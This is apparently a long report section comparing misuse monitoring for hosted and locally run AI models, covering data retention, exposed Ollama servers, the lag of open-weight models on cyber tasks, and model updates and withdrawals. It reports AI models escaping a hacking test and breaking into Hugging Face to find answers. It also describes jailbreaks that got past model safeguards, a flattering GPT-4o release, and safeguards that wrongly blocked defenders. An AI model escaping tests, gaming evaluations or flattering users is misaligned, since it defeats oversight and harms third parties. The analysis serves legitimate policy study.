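Some contracts forbid retention, so the host deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. It can still run a classifier while the request is in memory, block the answer and count how often an account triggers a block. But staff can't later read what the customer asked, or search last month's traffic for a pattern they discovered today. This matters most for cases like the dating apps, where the evidence came from combining many exchanges.

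Confidential computing goes further, using hardware and software to stop even a machine's owner from reading the data on it. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone to process. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. Apple's staff cannot read the request, and the server deletes it after answering.

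Apple can still update the model on all of these servers, so Private Cloud Compute keeps one of the three safety functions of hosting, but it gives up most usage monitoring and the ability to trace misuse to a person. A classifier inside the sealed server could refuse harmful requests, but nobody could use the refusals to build a case against the sender. If users moved from ordinary hosted services to sealed ones, misuse would be harder to detect, even if hosting's total market share stayed the same.

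Splitting work between providers also hides it. The dating-app operators used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from elsewhere for suggested replies, and a third for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models, and OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that threat activity seldom stays on one platform. Each provider sees only part of the work, and that part may look harmless. The easy switching that weakens vendor lock-in therefore makes misuse harder to detect unless providers share what they find, even when every request goes to a hosted model.

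### Third-party hosts

A company that hosts other developers' models could carry out every step that Anthropic does, but many hosts keep much less data. Fireworks might notice from the metadata it logs by default that a customer's use had jumped a hundredfold overnight, which can be a sign of a stolen key, but it could not tell a phishing email from a sales letter using that metadata. OpenRouter normally stores its samples without a link to the account, so it could not trace them to the sender.

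A host's retention terms show what data it could review later, but not how thoroughly it reviews that data. All the threat reports discussed here come from companies that develop their own models, so outsiders have less evidence for judging hosts that don't develop their own.

Companies that host open-weight models also have weaker incentives to investigate. A customer banned by one host can use the same model through another the next day, so a strict host loses revenue and may prevent little harm. When Anthropic bans someone from Claude, that person loses access to a model that few companies offer. When a criminal uses a well-known model, newspapers are likely to name the developer rather than the host. A legal duty that applied to all hosts would reduce the problem of customers switching hosts, although a banned customer could still run the model at home.

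Some intermediaries are less trustworthy than either kind of provider. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. In one, a user whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. Anthropic could see this only because Moonshot had forwarded the request. Neither this user nor the engineers whose passwords and internal code Moonshot also forwarded had any way of knowing who was reading their requests.

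### The case for privacy

These examples also show why people object to monitoring. Prompts contain medical questions, legal problems, company secrets and half-formed opinions, and a provider that can read prompts to find criminals can read everyone else's too. In the base-rate example, the provider examines 100,000 accounts for every malicious one. If staff read every flagged account, about 99% of those accounts belong to innocent people.

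Using account history reduces the number of innocent accounts that human reviewers must read from about 10,000 to 200, but only if the provider keeps records on all 10 million accounts. Keeping those records for less time protects more people from leaks but makes slow misuse harder to find. Better classifiers only partly remove this trade-off.

A provider also can't fully control what happens to records once it has them. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Anthropic found that some resellers of access to Claude had saved their customers' conversations and sold them to other developers. A government could demand records to find dissidents, or a provider could gradually widen its definition of misuse. People may stop asking questions if they know a stranger may read them, and this loss does not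 appear in any threat report.

The privacy objection is strongest against keeping readable records of all users for long periods. It is weaker against a classifier that blocks a request and keeps nothing, or against human review that happens only after several independent warnings. But for a hospital or a law firm, even a small chance that an outsider reads a file may be unacceptable, however good the provider's review process is.

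### When safeguards block defenders

Monitoring also fails when it stops legitimate work. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and stolen credentials over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to hosted models for analysis, but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

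The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They did in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an emergency. It added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

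Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been its own models. While taking a test of hacking ability, they had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and was running them without its usual classifiers, so safeguards that might have stopped the attack were off. The defenders had been using public services, whose safeguards stopped them.

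OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams wider use of its models. Such programmes address the most predictable false refusals, which affect people whose work resembles an attacker's. But a firm has to join before it needs help, and it must identify itself to the provider. *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company PromptArmor, adds that Anthropic's equivalent programme covers Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and that many organisations could not accept logging and human review of data that contains passwords.

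Hugging Face left closed hosted models to avoid the refusals and to keep the credentials in-house. It could have avoided the refusals by using GLM-5.2 through a third-party host, but keeping the credentials in-house required running the model itself. A provider that refuses too much therefore mainly pushes customers towards open-weight models, which they may still use through a host, while retaining too much data gives customers a reason to leave hosting altogether.

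Either response could reduce the traffic that a careful provider can monitor. A firm that buys servers and trains staff for emergencies can later use both for routine work at little extra cost. Hugging Face already had the servers and the expertise, but an insurer that suffered a similar break-in would probably have neither, and might have to wait for a provider to approve its account while the attacker was still in its systems.

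## Misuse and monitoring when models run locally

Providers can write threat reports because their users' requests pass through their machines. Nobody has equivalent records of requests to models that people run themselves. Outsiders can still find some of these models because their owners have left them open to the internet.

### Ollama servers open to the internet

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, looked for such models together with Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines. They searched for computers running Ollama, which by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. An owner can change one setting to let other machines use it, perhaps so that colleagues can share a model. If the owner doesn't add a password or other protection, strangers can then use it too.

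SentinelLABS published the results in *Silent Brothers* in January 2026. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. If the scanners recorded each host once a day, they found only about 25,000 on an average day.

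We can't estimate from these figures how many people run models locally. The scan can't detect a laptop with Ollama's default settings or a hospital server behind a firewall. The 175,000 open hosts would imply almost 9 million Ollama users if one in 50 leaves the program open to the internet, but fewer than a million if one in five does. Nobody knows the true proportion. The number of open hosts could also fall while local use grew, if owners became more careful.

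Not all of these hosts are local. SentinelLABS found that 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on home and telecom networks. It could not classify the networks of 16 to 19% of hosts. A cloud company can switch off a machine it rents out, but nobody can switch off one in someone's home as easily.

Just over 48% of hosts reported support for tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code, read files or contact another service. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger might use the model to reach the owner's data. But a host can offer a model that supports tools without connecting it to any, so 48% is closer to an upper limit on the share of hosts that strangers could exploit this way.

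In the scan, SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, that gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because many hosts don't reveal their instructions. The instructions don't show what anyone asked the model to do, so the scan did not measure misuse.

An attacker who uses someone else's open server gets computing at the owner's expense. For the attacker, it works like a hosted model, except that the owner, who could read the requests, probably doesn't know about them. Requests the attacker sends out through a home connection also appear to come from an ordinary household, so they are harder for websites to block. Most of the models were small, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Models of that size may be good enough to write spam, but the ones that most worry security agencies are far larger.

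### Whether criminals have moved to local models

Many people on crime forums want to run their own models to avoid refusals, account bans and scrutiny. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes more ambition than success. Forum members put the cost of a local setup at $5,000 to $50,000 and expected training to take 3 to 12 months. One seller of hacking tools called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive".

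Check Point also cites test results from RAPTOR, an open-source tool for security research. Hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently wrote attack code that would compile, at about three cents per security flaw. Code from models running on Ollama was often broken.

A single developer wrote VoidLink, the most advanced malware in Check Point's digest, with a hosted commercial coding tool from ByteDance. It has more than 88,000 lines of code and took less than a week to write. Check Point at first thought a team had spent months on it, and discovered the AI's role only because the developer had carelessly exposed internal files. Attackers may therefore have good reason to keep using hosted models, although hosting did not prevent the misuse in this case.

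Check Point acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from forums, where more capable attackers leave far fewer traces. A skilled group with a good local model would have no reason to ask strangers for advice. Two of the models forum members had installed date from 2023, so the models' age may explain some of their disappointment.

A service that claims to run its own model may instead rely on commercial ones. Xanthorox was sold to criminals as a private, self-hosted AI, but in late 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google closed the accounts and projects behind the service. It could expose Xanthorox partly because the service used Gemini. A criminal service that really ran its own model would not appear in Google's logs, so we can't infer from this case how common such services are.

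In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were still registering accounts automatically, moving between free trials and using intermediaries to hide who they were, all to use hosted models. They would have little reason to do this if local models worked equally well for them.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a different trend in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint collected more than 22 million posts about AI and crime and concluded that criminals increasingly run tools on their own machines and have less need to seek help or buy services on forums. The report gives no figure for how many do. Fewer requests for help could mean that criminals have moved to local models, but could also mean that they have moved to private chat groups or become more skilled with hosted models. The report also describes criminals building ways around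 the safeguards of commercial models, so by its account they still use hosted models.

| Source | Period | Main evidence | Finding on local models | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Late 2025 | Use of Gemini, and English- and Russian-language forums | A supposedly self-hosted service relied on commercial models | Sells hosted models and security services |
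| Check Point Research | January to February 2026 | Mostly crime forums | Strong interest, poor results | Sells security products |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | Posts on forums and in chat channels | A shift towards local tools, with no share given | Sells the monitoring of criminal channels that its report recommends |

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Check Point's evidence ends in February, before several more capable open-weight models came out. Crimes may also differ in how capable a model they need. Once a small model writes convincing phishing emails, a fraudster gains little from a better one. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software has more reason to want the best model available. If criminals move to local models, the simpler work will probably move first, and the forum evidence is consistent with that.

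### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether open-weight models could do the harder work. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that had performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

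The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. The easiest suited someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, while the eight hardest required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

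The second kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had been released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber tasks even at release.

AISI's overall estimate of a four to seven month lag therefore applies only to the best open-weight model. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, but the apparent narrowing since then is based on only a few models. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

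| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Its own set of cyber tests | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The fourth row comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai is another name for Zhipu. The October estimate is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It is the newest of these estimates, but it doesn't show that the lag has grown since July because it comes from a different index.

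Measuring the lag between open-weight and closed models in months also doesn't show how much their abilities differ. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release in July. In one test, models had to write code to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained the most serious kind of control, running whatever code they chose, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

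Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it that April, a lag of about three months if measured by first success. The lag is longer if measured by reliable success, since the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Closed models have since moved further ahead in absolute terms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. With their cyber safeguards switched off for the test, both models broke in on every completed run.

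### What a shorter lag does to monitoring

Provider monitoring fully covers a dangerous ability only while it is limited to closed models. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, people with suitable hardware can use it without an outside company watching. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

Suppose a new closed model can find 8,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 1,000 a month. If open-weight models take ten months to catch up, defenders fix every flaw with two months to spare. A lag of seven months leaves 1,000 flaws unfixed, and a lag of four months leaves 4,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a few months can matter.

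Anthropic tried to use this period by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, can also build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

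The largest open-weight models need hardware that few casual criminals could afford, though a well-funded gang might buy or rent it. Others would have to run these models through a third-party host, which could in principle monitor their use.

In practice, hosting providers may not stop misuse. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used hosted GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Including preparation, they spent more than $100,000 on API requests for the Firefox work. Similar attempts against Chrome failed. None of the providers they used, including the model's developer, Zhipu, refused or blocked any requests. A provider might have flagged the traffic for later review without telling them, but the Firefox attacks were already working by then.

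People disagree about how much harm has followed. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for attacks, so restricting closed models can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. That conclusion is too strong if the remaining gap is as large as in the Chrome test, where some closed models could take full control and Kimi K3 could not.

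Lambert had argued that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. In October, developers disclosed a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it. One reason for standing by it is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

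The lack of obvious damage is weak evidence of how many criminals run such models privately. It is better evidence of how much harm they cause, because a successful attack has victims no matter where the model ran. But victims may take months to discover a theft, and some never report it.

### Detecting attacks at the target

An attacker who runs a model locally can hide the prompts but not every later step of the attack. For example, a phishing email has to reach someone's inbox, and an intruder has to act on the victim's machines.

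Defenders can act on such traces without knowing which model the attacker used. In the same May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google found the exploit and helped the tool's maker deal with the flaw, possibly before anyone exploited it. The exploit's code contained an invented severity score and unusually tidy explanations, which convinced Google that an AI model had helped to write it. Google did not think the model was Gemini, so it probably could not have found the plan in its own usage logs.

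PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, shows how provider monitoring and device protection can overlap. It sends a description of what is on the screen to Gemini, which returns instructions on where to tap. Google closed the accounts and other resources behind it, but its operators designed it so that they could supply new access keys remotely. Android's built-in protection also blocks known versions of the program on the phone, and would still do so if the operators switched to a model on their own server.

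Detecting attacks at the target has disadvantages that provider monitoring avoids. Each organisation has to defend itself, and a small insurer can't afford the security staff of a large bank. A provider can sometimes link hundreds of victims to one account and close it, while each victim usually sees only one attack. If the attacker routes traffic through strangers' home internet connections, blocking those addresses may achieve little. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to search actively for intruders because monitoring alone can't detect every threat (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

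Cheap automated attacks make defenders' work harder even if each one is unsophisticated. An organisation that stops 99% of 1,000 attacks lets ten through. If the number rises to 10,000, it has to stop 99.9% to let only ten through. Whitehouse describes this kind of activity in November 2026 as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace.

The laboratory results don't measure how well defenders would cope. AISI's 32-step network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes it might be caught early in a real company. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but success there doesn't show how often a well-staffed security team would notice an attack in time.

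Some kinds of misuse are hard to detect at the target before they cause harm. If someone used a local model to help develop a biological weapon, the first sign at the target might be people falling ill. Suppliers of dangerous materials could check their customers, but monitoring a computer network would not help detect the attack in the same way.

### Checks before people download a model

Open-weight models reach most users through a few developers and download sites. SentinelLABS found hosts across thousands of networks, but the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, were the most common by every count it used. A popular download site could therefore affect a large share of ordinary users by testing models before listing them, or by checking who is requesting the most dangerous ones.

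A distributor has much less information about misuse than a host. It may know who downloaded a model but not what they did with it, and a fraudster's download looks the same as a hospital's. Anyone who has a copy can pass it on, perhaps through a site with no checks. Identity checks would inconvenience honest users, and a determined criminal could get the model elsewhere, but the checks might still deter people with only a passing interest in causing harm.

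Developers have more control because they can test a model before anyone else has it. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments first.

Two weeks is short compared with a lag of four to seven months. But until the weights are public, a developer can repeat or lengthen such a delay if tests go badly, and it can also decide not to publish the weights at all.

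### Safeguards built in during training

According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to make the model refuse malicious tasks. Zhipu can apply the screening and monitoring on its own service, but a user who downloads the weights can run the model without them, leaving only the refusal training, which comes with every copy.

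People with access to a model's weights can often remove its refusal training. Even without removing it, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude with its safeguards on. AISI met little resistance from GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. Refusal training may still discourage a casual user, but it can't replace a host that notices repeated attempts.

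A developer could instead try to keep a dangerous ability from forming by removing the relevant material from the training data, since users can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. To test how well this works, researchers can train two models identically except for removing the dangerous material from one model's data, then check whether the filtered model is worse at harmful tasks but equally good at others. They also need to measure how much further training it takes to restore the missing knowledge, since anyone who downloads the model can attempt that.

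Filtering training data works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer might leave out detailed papers on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at answering letters for an insurer. Finding flaws in programs, however, uses much the same knowledge as writing or repairing programs, so removing that knowledge would make the model a poor programmer. A user can also put the missing documents in a filtered model's prompt, and a capable model may be able to use them.

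Developers may not want to remove cyber skills from their models. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have such tools too. Hugging Face's staff relied on similar skills in GLM-5.2 when the hosted models refused to help them investigate a break-in at the company.

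## Updates, withdrawals and security patches

A downloaded model keeps the faults and safeguards it had when it was downloaded. A host can at any time change the model its customers use, the safeguards around it or the software that runs it.

| What changes | Hosted use | Local use |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | The developer makes new versions, and the host chooses which one answers | The user installs a new file or keeps the old one, unless the operating system's maker controls the model |
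| Safeguards around the model, such as classifiers and standing instructions | The host changes them for all customers at once | The user can add, change or remove them |
| The program that loads the model and handles requests | The host updates its own machines | Outside programmers write the update, and the user decides whether to install it |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had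 limited flattery.

Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for flattery and decided to trust the trial.

By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This removed much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both the fault and the repair reached users within days, without any action on their part.

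If people had run GPT-4o themselves, anyone who had not installed the update would have avoided the fault. But the people in the trial had liked the new version, so some local users might have kept it even after the developer published a correction, and the developer would not have known who they were.

### Retirement and protest

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong complaints, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It acknowledged that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and that some preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez,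 2026). OpenAI also retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after its launch.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That percentage may understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

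The protests show a non-technical difficulty with central updates. A provider may have good reason to withdraw a model that encourages unhealthy attachment, but the attached users are also customers, and in this case their complaints kept the model available for another six months.

### Fixed versions and changing safeguards

Software developers often need a model's behavior to stay the same, so providers let them request a fixed version through the API instead of a general name that may later point to a newer version. The provider announces when it will retire that fixed version, and customers have until then to test a replacement.

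Consumers usually have less control. In the year after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same name. When OpenAI retired the model from the app, the company left the API unchanged. Workplaces and schools can use some older models for a limited transition period under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

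A model's safeguards can change even when its version is fixed. Anthropic changed the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 at least twice after its release. In July 2026 it added one that blocked more cyber requests, including some harmless ones from routine coding. When this classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, which it had deliberately made very broad at launch, to let more harmless questions through. A firm could therefore see its results change twice even though Fable 5's parameters had stayed the same.

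### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. That Friday afternoon, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

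Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A provider may have account details for its customers but still lack the one fact a government cares about, and a restriction meant for some users then applies to all of them.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. If so, the withdrawal took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable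 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. The government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Whether customers left

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study of OpenRouter's traffic, argues that Anthropic lost customers because of the withdrawal. It reports that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose to 6.7%. The timing fits this explanation, but Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 four days after Fable 5 was withdrawn, and a capable new model at a tenth of the price might have gained as much share even without the withdrawal.

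The token volumes are also hard to explain as a simple shift from Anthropic to GLM. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens between those two weeks, while GLM's rose by more than five times as much. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share had fallen partly because everyone else's traffic had grown faster.

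On AI Gateway, Anthropic received 65% of spending in May, 61% in June and 65% in July. The dip coincides with the withdrawal, but Vercel notes that the June figure was in line with the figure for April, when Fable 5 did not yet exist.

After Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel concludes that the work came back but from different customers. However, teams had only about four days in June to try the model, so most of its July users would probably have been new even without an interruption. The nine-in-ten figure also doesn't show how many of the early teams returned. Ramp reports that the share of businesses on its platform paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July.

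These records show no clear sign of a lasting loss. They are also a weak test, because few firms could have built much around a model that had been available for three days. Withdrawing a model that had been part of customers' products for a year would do more damage.

Firms might still become more cautious about depending on hosted American models. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators warned that customers would delay deployment or turn to foreign models to guard against sudden withdrawals. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Sam Bresnick agreed that unpredictable policy made matters worse, but thought firms chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt.

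### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

In July the government turned its attention to models that it had no comparable way to withdraw. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. US officials accused the company of training K3 on Fable 5's answers, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's view that Fable 5 had come out too late to have much influence on K3.

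Several of the options under discussion would have restricted the companies that host models. Officials considered barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. An earlier draft order, which the administration had dropped, would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, according to a source cited in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Other options included sanctioning the developers and adding them to the Entity List, which effectively cuts a foreign company off from American business unless it has a licence.

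Rules on hosts would affect large and small models differently. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than seven of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips can hold. Few of its users could run it themselves, so stopping American hosts from offering it would end most ordinary access in the United States. If a model fits on a laptop, the same rule could lead customers to run it at home, where no company could detect misuse. A strict liability rule might also reduce monitoring if it led careful hosts to drop Chinese models and customers moved to careless hosts abroad.

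The proposals divided the industry. A group of 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions, which OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later supported. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Critics saw a commercial motive, since restrictions on cheap Chinese rivals would help companies that sell closed models.

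The White House backed away from a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models and defended open models in general, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still threatened sanctions over what he called industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. By mid-October, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Congress was considering narrower bills on government use. One would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a defence bill would extend restrictions to models derived from Chinese models.

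### Why nobody can recall a copy

Users lose access to a closed model when its host stops serving it, but a downloaded model is a file on someone else's disk and runs without contacting its developer. Removing the original from a download site therefore doesn't affect existing copies. When OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that it could not add safeguards to released copies or revoke access to them.

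A government can forbid people to use a copy of a model, and organisations that face audits would mostly obey. For example, an American software company that sells to federal agencies might replace a Chinese model even before the procurement bills became law. But a criminal with a copy of the same model has no such reason to delete it.

Governments have more influence over models that don't exist yet. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Losing that access would delay its next model, but existing copies of Kimi K3 would be as capable as before.

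Developers can also stop publishing new versions. Bresnick sees early signs that officials in Beijing are debating whether to keep China's most advanced models from foreigners. A firm that relied on regular updates might then have to move to another family of models.

### A flaw in Ollama

The program that runs a model also needs security patches. In 2026, Ollama, one such program, had a memory-disclosure flaw (CVE-2026-7482), a type of flaw that lets an attacker read data a program is holding in memory. That data could include prompts and answers, so people who chose to run models locally for privacy could lose that privacy by using an outdated version.

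A hosting company fixes security flaws on its own servers, and its customers may never hear of them. Fixing a flaw in Ollama means installing a new version on every machine that runs it. Unpatched flaws are most dangerous for owners who have opened their servers to the internet, and SentinelLABS's scan suggests that perhaps 25,000 such servers are reachable on an average day.

Repeated scans could measure how fast owners install a fix, because anyone who can connect to an Ollama server can read its version number. But researchers would have to follow the same servers over time, and many open hosts show up only once. A vulnerable server that is missing from the next scan may have changed its internet address or gone offline without getting the fix.

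Many servers can also remain vulnerable for months even when most are patched quickly. Suppose 25,000 servers are vulnerable, 60% of them get the fix in the first week, and a tenth of those still vulnerable get it each month after that. Six months later, about 5,300 would still be vulnerable. Attackers can find those servers with automated internet scans as easily as researchers can.

### How long old models stay in use

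Customers of hosted models move to new models quickly but not completely. In Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), Opus 4.8 received 28.0% and Opus 4.6, two versions older, still received 6.9%. That was about four times as much as Opus 4.7, the version between them. Some customers may have skipped a version because the old one worked well enough. Opus 4.5, by then about eight months old, was down to 0.7%. Customers still using a hosted model when it is retired have to stop using it.

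Local models have no withdrawal date. Qwen2 and Gemma2, two of the three most common model families in the SentinelLABS scan results published in January 2026, first appeared in mid-2024. The scan shows that models more than a year old can remain available on machines that strangers can reach. It counted installed models, many of which may have sat idle, so it can't show that people used old models more in local deployment than in hosted.

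An old model is usually less capable than a new one, which limits the help it can give an attacker. The greater risk is to its user, because it may make mistakes or follow malicious instructions that a later version would resist.

### The few people behind local software

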